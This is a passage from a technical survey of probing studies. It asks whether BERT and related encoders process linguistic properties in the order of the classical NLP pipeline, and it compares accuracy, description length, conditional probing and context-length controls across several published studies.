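Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using real POS tags and the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
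|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75% longer. Memorising a tag for every word takes a large probe or many examples. With the variational code, training cut the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Accuracy at layer 0 was misleadingly higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, whereas the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

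Code length also separated layers 1 and 2 more reliably than accuracy did. The code lengths stayed well apart across five random seeds for the probe's training, but the layer with the higher accuracy changed with the seed. Layer 1 was ahead with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% to 97.38%). Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy could therefore have placed POS at either layer.

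On the edge-probing tasks, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the look-up table had random weights. For POS at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The online and variational codes sometimes gave different rankings. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one, at 56,800 bits against 54,300, but the online code was shorter for the trained model, at 55,000 bits against 65,000. For NER, the variational code was shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2, while the online code was very slightly shorter at layer 2, so description length can also leave the best layer uncertain.

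Accuracy does not always mislead. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier study of small RoBERTa models that found the same trends with edge probing as with description length. They argue that it is reasonable to use probes of the same capacity to compare vectors of the same size, even if the probes learn part of the task themselves.

### Conditional probing

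Probing studies often compare a layer with layer 0 by training one probe on each and subtracting the scores. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing and point out that it can miss information a layer adds if the layer has also lost other information. For example, a layer might mark "close" as a verb in one sentence and an adjective in another but no longer contain the tags of unambiguous words such as "Leipzig". A probe on that layer could score lower than a probe on layer 0, even though layer 0 doesn't distinguish the two uses of "close".

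Their solution is to give the probe the baseline vector $B$ along with the layer's vector $R$. They train one probe on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros and another on $B$ joined to $R$, then subtract the uncertainties:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

The score now measures only the information the layer adds, with no deduction for information it has dropped. With an unrestricted predictor, the two methods would give the same result whenever $R$ identifies the word, because the predictor could recover $B$ from $R$. A linear probe may be unable to recover $B$.

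Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the 12-layer RoBERTa, with layer 0 as the baseline. Subtracting the uncertainties they report gives these values, in bits:

| Task | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | baselined | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 | layer 4 |
| POS | conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 | layer 8 |
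| Dependencies | baselined | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 | layer 4 |
| Dependencies | conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 | layer 4 |
| NER | baselined | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 | layers 4–6 |
| NER | conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 | layer 5 |

With baselined probing, POS information appears to fall by 20% between layer 4 and layer 12. With conditional probing, it falls by only 4% from its peak. Later layers lose the POS information that a linear probe could already get from layer 0, but keep the information that comes from context. Conditioning also makes the decline smaller for dependencies, but makes little difference for NER.

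The change shows how fragile the best-layer rule is. Under conditional probing, POS is most decodable at layer 8, after both dependencies and NER, which would reverse the textbook order. But the POS values for layers 3 to 11 differ by at most 0.003 bits, so the exact peak means little. The layer where each curve first nears its peak is more informative. POS reaches 95% of its peak at layer 2, dependencies and NER at layer 3, and sentence sentiment, which Hewitt and colleagues also tested, at layer 7. These layers are the same with either method. Conditional probing therefore extends the range of layers where POS is easy to decode but doesn't change where that range starts.

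Conditional probing can test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity explains why ELMo's layer 1 has higher POS accuracy than layer 2. Baselined probing gives 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so word identity accounts for about half of it. Layer 1 still scores higher, although layer 2 had higher selectivity.

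### Choices that remain

All these measures depend on the predictor family, and usable information provides no basis for choosing one. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, so a linear family tests whether the property is linearly readable. Another option is to report results for several families. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), which applies conditional usable information to models that generate motion, reports linear probes, a fixed MLP and tuned probes. Description length also requires a choice of family, although its results varied little across the probe designs Voita and Titov tried.

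Estimates of usable information also depend on the amount of data, because usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family and a researcher has to find that predictor from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error. For $N$ examples, the limit typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and it is larger for more flexible families. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the 2020 argument by including the data in the definition. Its measure is the drop in uncertainty for a probe that has seen a particular set of $N$ examples, and it can be negative. With few examples of English dependency labels, probes on BERT and similar models overfitted and did worse than a guess based on label frequencies, while probes on fastText already did better than that guess. As $N$ grows, the measure approaches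 the usable information for the probe's family.

Description length has no such limit because every additional label adds to the code, so researchers can compare raw code lengths only on the same data set. To compare across data sets, *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the length of the uncompressed code by the length of the compressed one. In the 800-label example, the ratio is 4.6 for layer A and 3.0 for layer B. The result still depends on the block sizes. If Alice sent the first 200 labels uncompressed instead of the first 100, the totals would be 1,000 and 1,200 bits, and layer B's code would be only 20% longer.

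Conditional probing also requires researchers to choose a baseline. Layer 0 works well for measuring what context contributes, but researchers could instead use the layer below to measure what each layer makes newly usable. That would be close to the gains used to calculate the expected layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends choosing a baseline that fits the scientific question, even if it is not a layer of the model, and pairing it with a ceiling that shows how well the full input can predict the label.

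## What order did the studies of BERT find?

Tenney, Das and Pavlick published their study of BERT in 2019, before most of the information-based measures existed, so they relied on expected layer and centre of gravity. They froze the weights of two BERT models, one with 12 layers and one with 24, and ran eight edge-probing tasks on each. Six were steps of the classical pipeline: POS tags, constituents, dependencies, entities, semantic roles and coreference. The two newer tasks were relation classification and semantic proto-roles. Relation classification labels the link between two nouns, such as cause and effect. Semantic proto-roles replace the single role label with several yes/no properties of a participant, such as whether it was aware of the event or still existed afterwards.

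These are the results for the 24-layer model, in order of expected layer:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| POS | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |

Ranked by expected layer, the six pipeline tasks meet all the ordering requirements of the classical programs. POS tagging comes first, both kinds of parsing come before semantic roles, and coreference comes last. The distances between tasks vary a lot, with coreference almost three layers above semantic roles but constituents 0.4 layers above POS tags. All eight expected layers are in the lower half of the model.

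The centres of gravity are higher and closer together than the expected layers. A probe that gave equal weight to layers 0 to 24 would have a centre of gravity of 12, and the values for relations and proto-roles are close to that because their weights were nearly equal. This explains why proto-roles come last by expected layer but second by centre of gravity. Among the pipeline tasks, the only change in order is that semantic roles come before dependencies, by 0.12 layers. Fayyaz and colleagues found that BERT's vectors have about the same length at every layer, so vector length distorts the mixing weights less than it does in XLNet.

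Tenney, Das and Pavlick also measured how unevenly each set of weights and gains was spread across the layers. The weights for syntactic tasks concentrated on a few layers, while information for semantic tasks was spread across most of the model. For relations and proto-roles, the scores kept improving almost to the top layer. The researchers left open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether semantic information is harder to localise in any model.

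In the 24-layer model, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers attributed the early gains to shortcuts. For example, a noun just before a verb is usually its subject, so a probe can label many pairs correctly from shallow patterns. Only the harder pairs need higher layers. When a task's weights were highly concentrated, the largest weights were on or just above the last layers that improved its score.

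The most important layers for each task had roughly the same relative depth in both models, and the tasks generally came in the same order. The larger model spread the pipeline's steps over about twice as many layers. If each step needed a fixed number of layers, the steps would have appeared at the same layer numbers in both models.

### Where do entities belong?

The paper's abstract gives the order as POS tagging, parsing, NER, semantic roles and coreference. Its results section leaves out NER and gives the order as POS tags, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. An earlier abstract on Google Research's website also leaves out NER.

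By both statistics, entities come after constituents but before dependencies, so the numbers support the abstract's placement of NER after parsing only if "parsing" means finding constituents. Which kind of parsing is meant matters little for the textbook order, which allows NER before or after parsing, but it has led to different accounts of the same result. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) describes the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick found as POS tagging, NER, dependency parsing and coreference.

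An average also describes entities poorly, because a probe can classify many names at layer 1 but needs later layers for a long tail of harder ones. Suppose 60% of the gain came at layer 1 and the other 40% at layer 10. The expected layer would be 0.6 + 4.0 = 4.6, almost the value in the table, although none of the gain would come at layers 4 or 5. The easy names therefore give entities a low expected layer, while the centre of gravity for entities is within half a layer of that for semantic roles.

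*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the measurements on the 12-layer model but disputed the pipeline interpretation, partly because whether entities or dependencies come first depends on the length of the examples.

### Two sentences, layer by layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick tested whether individual sentences follow the average order. They gave probes access to progressively more layers of the 12-layer BERT and compared the labels the probes assigned to the same words. The model's input had no capital letters, which removed a common clue that a word is a name.

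One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat easily" and "toronto" is a baseball team. The entity probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and the label changed to organisation between layers 3 and 7. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic role probes had already labelled "toronto" as the thing affected. Semantic role labelling, supposedly the later step, therefore came first, and the researchers suggest that it helped to correct the entity label, since a person can beat a team but not a city.

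The other begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". "China today" is the name of a broadcaster, but "today" looks like an ordinary time expression.

| Task | First label | Later label | Layers where it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS of "today" | common noun | proper noun | 3–5 |
| Entity type | date | organisation | 4–5 |
| Semantic role | time of the event | the one who acts | 6–9 |

Here the corrections follow the textbook order, from part of speech to entity type to semantic role. Unlike in a classical pipeline, the first labels were not final.

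"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" concludes that BERT can adjust its pipeline dynamically, using higher-level information to revise lower-level decisions. The examples are compatible with this but don't establish it. Each probe is a separately trained classifier, so a changed label may partly reflect a difference between probes. Even if the change comes from BERT, the role information for "toronto" may not have affected its entity type. Both could depend on "playoffs" and "hits", with the entity type becoming decodable at a later layer.

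### A rougher version of the order from whole sentences

At the same conference, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reported in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* that BERT's lower layers capture surface features, its middle layers syntax and its top layers semantics. They used the 12-layer model and ten tests of whole-sentence properties, with no marked spans. For each test, a classifier received one vector per layer, taken from the special token BERT places at the start of a text.

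| Test | Category | Layer 1 | Best score | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 | 3 | 69.5 |
| Which word occurs in the sentence | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 | 4 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 | 6 | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases | syntax | 63.6 | 84.1 | 7 | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | syntax | 50.3 | 87.0 | 9 | 86.4 |
| Singular or plural subject | semantics | 77.6 | 88.1 | 6 | 84.0 |
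| Singular or plural object | semantics | 76.7 | 82.2 | 7 | 78.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantics | 82.2 | 90.0 | 9 | 89.5 |
| Swapped clauses | semantics | 53.9 | 78.7 | 9 | 74.9 |
| One noun or verb replaced at random | semantics | 49.9 | 65.2 | 12 | 65.2 |

The surface tests clearly peak first, but the syntactic and semantic tests overlap. Subject number, a semantic test, and tree depth, a syntactic one, both peak at layer 6. The syntactic test for disturbed word order peaks as late as the semantic tests for tense and swapped clauses, though the peak for tense means little because its scores at layers 5 to 12 differ by only half a point. The test for a randomly replaced word is the only semantic one that peaks later than every syntactic test. Classing tense and number as semantic is also debatable, because both are often visible in a word ending and a classifier may need little information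 about meaning to predict them.

Jawahar and colleagues also ran the tests on BERT with random weights. The random model did better than the trained one on sentence length from layer 6 upwards, with a gap of 21.4 points at layer 12. Training therefore made sentence length harder to read from the higher layers. The trained model did much better on most other tests.

In a separate experiment, Jawahar and colleagues studied phrases without training a classifier. They built vectors for 3,000 labelled phrases and 500 other word sequences, then grouped them into ten clusters by similarity. They compared the clusters with the phrase types using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for no match and 1 for a perfect one. The score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 8. Layer 8 may still contain phrase information, since top-level phrases are easiest to predict at layer 7. Clustering detects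 phrase type only if it is among the main differences between vectors, while a trained classifier can pick out less prominent differences.

The same study offers clearer evidence that distance affects depth. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "are" has to agree with "keys", although the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. Such an intervening noun is called an attractor. Jawahar and colleagues masked the verb and trained a classifier on its vector to predict whether it should be singular or plural:

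| Attractors | Average distance from subject to verb | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 40.4 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 |

Without an attractor, layer 1 is nearly enough for the classifier. With one attractor, layer 1 does worse than guessing, probably because its vector mostly reflects the nearest noun, and the score nearly doubles by layer 8. With three or four attractors, the best layer moves up to 9, but its scores are still only about 50% on a question with two possible answers. Higher layers therefore reduce the influence of the wrong noun but don't solve the hardest cases.

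Jawahar and colleagues also tried to reconstruct BERT's sentence vectors by combining its layer 0 word vectors with information about each word's position. They described position in several ways, including counting from either end of the sentence and following the path through its parse tree. In layers 1 to 4, counting from the right gave an error at least as low as any other description. From layer 5 upwards, the parse tree gave a lower error than any other description, including random trees. This fits the other evidence that syntactic structure becomes prominent in the middle layers.

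### Dutch and multilingual BERT

All of this evidence was about English. De Vries and colleagues tested BERTje, a BERT model trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They probed both 12-layer models for POS tags, dependency labels, entities and coreference in Dutch, using six data sets, and reported roughly the same order as in English.

The researchers relied mainly on mixing weights, which peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then fell. The peak was always earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. They suggest that multilingual BERT has to start converting its vectors back into specific word pieces sooner because it chooses from so many languages. BERTje's probes also put more weight on layer 0 for every task except coreference. In multilingual BERT, the same word piece can belong to several languages, so its context-free vector at layer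 0 is less informative.

The weights for POS and for dependencies hardly changed between Wikipedia articles and news text, which suggests that the weights reflect the task more than the genre. The evidence for entities is weaker because accuracy varied only from 97.9% to 99.1%. It was high throughout because many word sequences in the Dutch entity data are not names, and a probe only has to label them as non-names. Coreference accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 72.9%.

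De Vries and colleagues then examined POS tagging more closely by training a separate probe on each of the 13 levels of both models. All 26 probes gave the correct tag for 85% of the test words. The researchers analysed the remaining 1,720, where at least one probe was wrong, and found that the curves differed by part of speech:

- Scores for grammatical words, such as determiners and pronouns, rose over roughly the first six layers and then mostly stayed level.
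- Nouns and names reached high scores early, while verbs kept improving for longer.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the higher layers.

Some errors appeared only in the middle of the model. BERTje's probes tagged the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") correctly in the lowest and highest layers, but as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The researchers think that BERTje's vectors may emphasise the word's name-like meaning over its grammatical class in those layers. POS tagging therefore has no single depth in these models. A layer number for the whole task averages over word classes that become easy to tag, and sometimes hard again, at different layers.

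### ELECTRA and XLNet

BERT learns by predicting hidden words. Fayyaz and colleagues compared it with ELECTRA and XLNet, two encoders that have the same number of layers but different training tasks. ELECTRA learns to detect which words in a text another model has replaced. XLNet predicts words in shuffled order, so it learns to use context from both sides.

For each layer, the researchers reported compression, the ratio of uncompressed to compressed code length, which is higher when the labels are easier to extract. In the table, the first number is the layer with the highest compression. The number in brackets is the first layer to reach 95% of that compression, calculated from the paper's results.

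| Task | BERT | ELECTRA | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 (7) | 8 (7) | 6 (4) |
| Entities | 9 (7) | 6 (5) | 4 (3) |
| Semantic roles | 7 (5) | 7 (5) | 4 (3) |
| Coreference | 9 (8) | 10 (10) | 9 (4) |

Coreference is last, or tied for last, in every column, but the other tasks do not follow the textbook order. In all three models, semantic roles peak at an earlier layer than dependencies and also come within 5% of their peak earlier. In BERT, entities peak two layers after semantic roles, although their expected layer in the 24-layer model was lower than that of semantic roles. These rules measure something different from expected layer, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do show that BERT-like models don't follow the full order in Tenney, Das and Pavlick's study under every reasonable measure.

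Fayyaz and colleagues compared models and concluded that linguistic information is concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. The table supports the claim about XLNet for three tasks. XLNet's coreference curve is almost flat from layer 5 to layer 9, so its peak at layer 9 is not informative. ELECTRA's advantage in the higher layers is clearest for coreference, where its compression reaches 5.88 at layer 10, compared with a maximum of 4.58 in BERT. But ELECTRA's peak for entities is three layers lower than BERT's.

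To summarise each curve, the researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its compression. The results, like averages of raw accuracy, are close to the midpoint. For BERT, the averages for dependencies, entities, semantic roles and coreference all lie between 6.3 and 6.5, a range too narrow to rank the tasks.

They suggest that the differences come from the training tasks. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict particular words at the top of the model, which may push out more general linguistic information. ELECTRA is trained to detect whether each word fits its context, so that information is more useful in its top layers. This is a hypothesis, and the three models differ in other ways, but it fits the dependency results. Compression falls by 49% in XLNet, 27% in BERT and 16% in ELECTRA between each model's best layer and layer 12.

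Further training for a single task also changed the top layers most. After the researchers trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compression for dependencies at layer 12 fell from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT and from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet. At layer 1, it fell by less than one unit in both models. The losses at the top usually moved the weighted averages to earlier layers, even though the tasks had not become easier to decode there.

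### The order of links within one parse

These studies report a single depth for constituents and one for dependencies, as if a whole parse appeared at once. *Derivational Probing* (2025) divides the parse into parts and tests which become decodable first. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small-scale structures are the links inside phrases, such as those from "a" and "major" to "stir". The large-scale structure consists of the links from the main verb, "caused", to "concert" and "stir". A model might build the phrases first and then connect them, start with the verb's links and then fill in the phrases, or do both in parallel.

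Edge probing can't test this because it supplies the linked words. The 2025 study instead uses a structural probe, which has to find the links. It learns a matrix $B$ that maps the word vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ to a space where their distance matches the number of links between the words in the parse:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert_2$$

In the example, "major" and "stir" should be at distance 1 and "major" and "caused" at distance 2. After training, an algorithm connects all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of the reference parse's links that appear in this tree, ignoring their direction and type.

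To find a depth for each part of the tree, the study trained this probe on a mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ for every $\ell$. It then calculated the expected layer from the gains, separately for the verb's links and for the links inside each phrase. The data were 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, 40,000 of them for training. An automatic parser supplied the reference parses. The sentences fell into four patterns, such as a subject with a direct object or a subject with a prepositional phrase.

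In both the 12-layer and 24-layer BERT, the verb's links had the highest expected layer in all four patterns. BERT therefore seems to form phrases first and connect them to the verb later. This resembles the order among tasks, where local information tends to come before information about the whole sentence. But links to the verb often span more words than links inside a phrase, and the attractor results suggest that distance alone can require higher layers. The study does not separate the effect of distance from that of position in the tree. In GPT-2, a decoder, the two kinds of links had similar expected layers, so the phrase-first pattern may not extend beyond encoders.

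The study also looked for a connection with agreement errors. It compared 1,000 sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" with copies that had the wrong verb form (here, "avoids"). The researchers hid each word in turn, recorded the probability BERT gave it, and combined the probabilities into a score for the sentence. The 12-layer model gave the better score to the correct sentence in 984 cases and the 24-layer model in 983.

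The verb's links tended to have a lower expected layer in the 12-layer model's failures than in its successes, and a higher one in the 24-layer model's failures than in its successes. In one successful sentence for the larger model, the subject and verb came together in the probe's space at around layer 5, compared with around layer 12 in one failure. The researchers infer that there is a best range of layers for connecting the phrases, and that connecting them earlier or later leads to errors.

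This is weak evidence because there were only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models differ in opposite directions. The reported error bars measure variation across repeated training of the probe, so they do not show how much the result depends on those few sentences. The failures chosen as illustrations are also unusual. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so BERT would have ranked the correct verb higher even if it had linked the verb to the wrong noun.

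## Is the order a product of the data and the measurement?

The order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick found in BERT depends partly on which examples the data sets contain and on how researchers calculate a depth from probe scores. Coreference links, for example, usually span more words than names do. If a model needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in later layers than entities, whether or not the model has anything like a pipeline.

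### Distance between the words

Slobodkin and colleagues tested this explanation on the 12-layer BERT, using all the original tasks except POS tagging. They define an example's context length as the distance in tokens from the start of its first span to the end of its last. In the Meridian Bank sentence, the context length is 0 for the name "Leipzig", 2 for the dependency between "it" and "close", and 6 for the coreference link between "Meridian Bank" and "it".

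The expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, relations and coreference rose as the researchers included longer examples. When they calculated it separately for context lengths of 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or more, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had found the opposite in the 24-layer model without controlling for context length. But if all the dependencies had a context length of at least 9 and all the entities were in the 3–5 range, dependencies would seem to come later than entities in the 12-layer model too.

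Here is an invented case in which the two tasks swap places only because one data set contains more long examples:

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Expected layer, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 60% | 4.8 |
| Entities | 4 | 8 | 10% | 4.4 |

Dependencies come first among both the short and the long examples, but second overall. (The last column assumes that context improves the score equally for short and long examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size.)

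To remove this effect, Slobodkin and colleagues borrowed a quantity from causal analysis, the natural direct effect. It compares two tasks after giving both the same mix of context lengths:

$$\text{NDE}_{1 \to 2} = \sum_{c} \left[\bar{E}_2(c) - \bar{E}_1(c)\right] P_1(c)$$

Here $\bar{E}_1(c)$ and $\bar{E}_2(c)$ are the expected layers of the two tasks at context length $c$, and $P_1(c)$ is the share of task 1's examples with that length. In the invented case, giving dependencies the same mix of context lengths as entities lowers their expected layer to 3.3, which is 1.1 layers below entities. Giving entities the same mix as dependencies raises their expected layer to 6.4, which is 1.6 layers above dependencies. Dependencies come first under both mixes, but the size of the gap depends on which mix is used.

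In the real data, matching the mix changed the gap between one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times as large, and shrank another gap by 0.73 layers, or 86%. It also reversed the order of some pairs. Choosing a mix for each task separately could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

The 196 rankings that can occur under some mix of the measured ranges are less than 4% of the 5,040 possible for seven tasks, so the result is less damaging than it may seem. Some of the 196 also need data sets that no one would collect, such as one in which every dependency is long. Semantic roles had a higher expected layer than constituents in every range, which is one requirement of the textbook order.

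The control is also incomplete. The top range has no upper limit, so it can contain both a ten-token name and a coreference link that spans forty tokens. Long examples may differ from short ones in other ways, such as their labels.

Whether distance distorts the result depends on the claim. A study can show that coreference becomes decodable in late layers on ordinary text even if long links are the reason. To claim that BERT handles coreference late because it is a higher-level task, a study has to rule out distance as an alternative explanation.

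### Gains from one layer to the next

In a classical pipeline, the tagger's place is where it adds the tags, however long later programs keep using them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that researchers should locate tasks in a transformer in the same way. They adapt conditional probing to measure what each layer adds to the one below:

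$$g_\ell = \max\left(0,\; \mathrm{Acc}([h^{(\ell)}; h^{(\ell-1)}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h^{(\ell-1)})\right), \qquad \mathrm{EMI}_\ell = \frac{g_\ell}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} g_k}$$

A layer's gain is the accuracy of a probe that receives the vectors of that layer and a lower one, minus the accuracy of a probe that receives only the lower layer's vectors. Emergent information (EMI) is the layer's share of all the gains.

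The layer with the largest gain need not be the one with the best score. In the invented four-layer model used earlier to explain the expected layer, single-layer POS accuracy was 0.80 at layer 0, then 0.91, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.90 at layers 1 to 4. Layer 2 has the best score, but layer 1 accounts for 79% of the gains when they are measured as simple differences between neighbouring layers.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested 12-layer BERT models for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They used two pairs of tasks, each with an easier and a harder version:

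- **POS tags.** The easier cases are words with their most frequent tag. The harder ones have a less usual tag, such as "close" as an adjective if it is more often a verb.
- **Dependency links.** The probe predicts how many words away a word's parent in the parse is, or its grandparent. For "branch" in the Meridian Bank sentence, the parent is "close" and the grandparent is "said".

These are averages over the seven models:

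| Task | Best layer | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gains, layer 1 | Share of gains, layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tags | 3.6 | 2.1 | 24% | 76% |
| Unusual tags | 6.1 | 1.3 | 35% | 77% |
| Parents | 6.1 | 2.1 | 20% | 67% |
| Grandparents | 6.7 | 2.0 | 16% | 61% |

In both pairs, the harder version scores best at a later layer than the easier one. The order is less consistent when measured by gains. Unusual tags then appear slightly earlier than usual ones, and grandparents come later than parents when comparing the share of the gains from the first few layers, but not when comparing the layers with the largest gain. Most of the information for all four tasks appears in the first three layers, even though the best scores are mostly near the middle of the model.

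The reversal for POS tags may not reflect the order of processing. A probe can predict most usual tags from layer 0, which leaves so little to gain that small differences between layers can decide which one has the largest gain. Across the two pairs, POS tags still come before dependency links in the averages. Kunz and Kuhlmann avoid that comparison because the tasks have different structures, and the order does not hold in every model. In German BERT, the first three layers account for 47% of the gains for usual tags but 69% for parents.

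Layer 1's contribution also varied widely between models. It supplied 44% of the gains for usual tags in Finnish BERT and none in German or Turkish BERT. The models differ in language, training data and some training details, so the study cannot show what caused this variation.

The early gains may also come partly from layer 1 giving each word access to its neighbours, rather than from what the layer learned in training. Voita and Titov found that contextual vectors from a randomly initialised ELMo were much better for probing than the look-up vectors alone. Untrained layers still mix information from different words, and a probe can learn to use the mixture. Calculating the same gains for an untrained copy of each BERT model would show how much of the early peak comes from training.

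The method is limited because each probe compares only two neighbouring layers. If a label becomes hard to read at one layer and easy again at the next, the method counts the recovery as new information. The cumulative probes used to calculate the expected layer avoid this problem because they have access to all the lower layers.

### Locating knowledge without a trained probe

A trained probe may itself learn part of the task. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) avoids this problem by using BERT's own predictions. Aoyama and Schneider call this approach behaviour-based, in contrast to structure-based methods, which train a classifier on the model's vectors.

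They took 55,590 tokens of English web reviews and hid one token at a time. They then fed the vector from each layer of the 12-layer BERT directly into the model's output layer, which normally receives only the top layer's vector. They recorded whether each prediction was the original word and whether it had the same part of speech as that word. They calculated expected layers from the gains in these two scores.

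The expected layer was 3.68 for matching the part of speech and 5.22 for matching the word. The part-of-speech score levelled off towards the middle layers, while the word score rose fairly steadily to the top. Aoyama and Schneider think this supports the earlier finding that syntactic information is concentrated in lower layers and semantic information is spread throughout the model.

The result shows that an early rise in part-of-speech information can appear without a trained probe. It is weaker evidence about semantics, because predicting the exact word requires grammar as well as meaning, and a prediction that matches the word will nearly always match its part of speech. The test therefore favours the reported order, and it doesn't cover parsing, entities, semantic roles or coreference separately. Aoyama and Schneider add that BERT's training prepares only the top layer for the output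 layer, so a wrong prediction from a lower layer doesn't show that the information is missing there.

Differences between word classes were larger than the difference between the two tests:

| Word class | Expected layer, part of speech | Expected layer, exact word |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Names | 6.68 | 8.05 |

Predicting that a hidden word is a name takes more layers on average than predicting exactly which determiner is missing. A corpus with more names would therefore give a later depth for POS tagging. The mix of context lengths causes the same kind of problem, but here distance is not the only factor. In one review, BERT did not rank the hidden word "us" first until layer 11, even though "we" and "our" both occurred nearby.

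Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used another method that needs no classifier. They averaged the vectors of sentences that share a syntactic structure, and did the same for sentences that share a meaning. In the very large model DeepSeek-V3, subtracting either average from a sentence's vector strongly affected its similarity to the sentences that shared that structure or meaning. The syntactic and semantic signals varied in strength differently across the layers, so the difference between them is not purely a product of trained probes. But this does not by itself establish the pipeline's order.

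### Which vector the probe receives

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the probes of Jawahar and colleagues and of Tenney, Das and Pavlick, and found the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of layers inconclusive. They then introduced GridLoc, a probe that considers token position as well as layer, and used it to examine variation across random seeds and training rounds. They found regularities stronger than those linked to layers, and they argue that depth alone may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

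Token position matters especially for the whole-sentence tests of Jawahar and colleagues, which used only the vector of the special token at the start of the text. For example, the tense of the main verb might be easy to read from the verb's own vector at layer 2 but from the special token's vector only at layer 9. A probe on the special token would then measure when the information arrived there, and would place the task much deeper than a probe on the verb would.

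The text around a word can also affect the result. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) tested 58 word properties, including frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, in five encoders and five decoders. Each word's vector was taken from the word alone, from the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and from an average over 50 natural sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained linear probes and measured their selectivity, using shuffled labels as the control.

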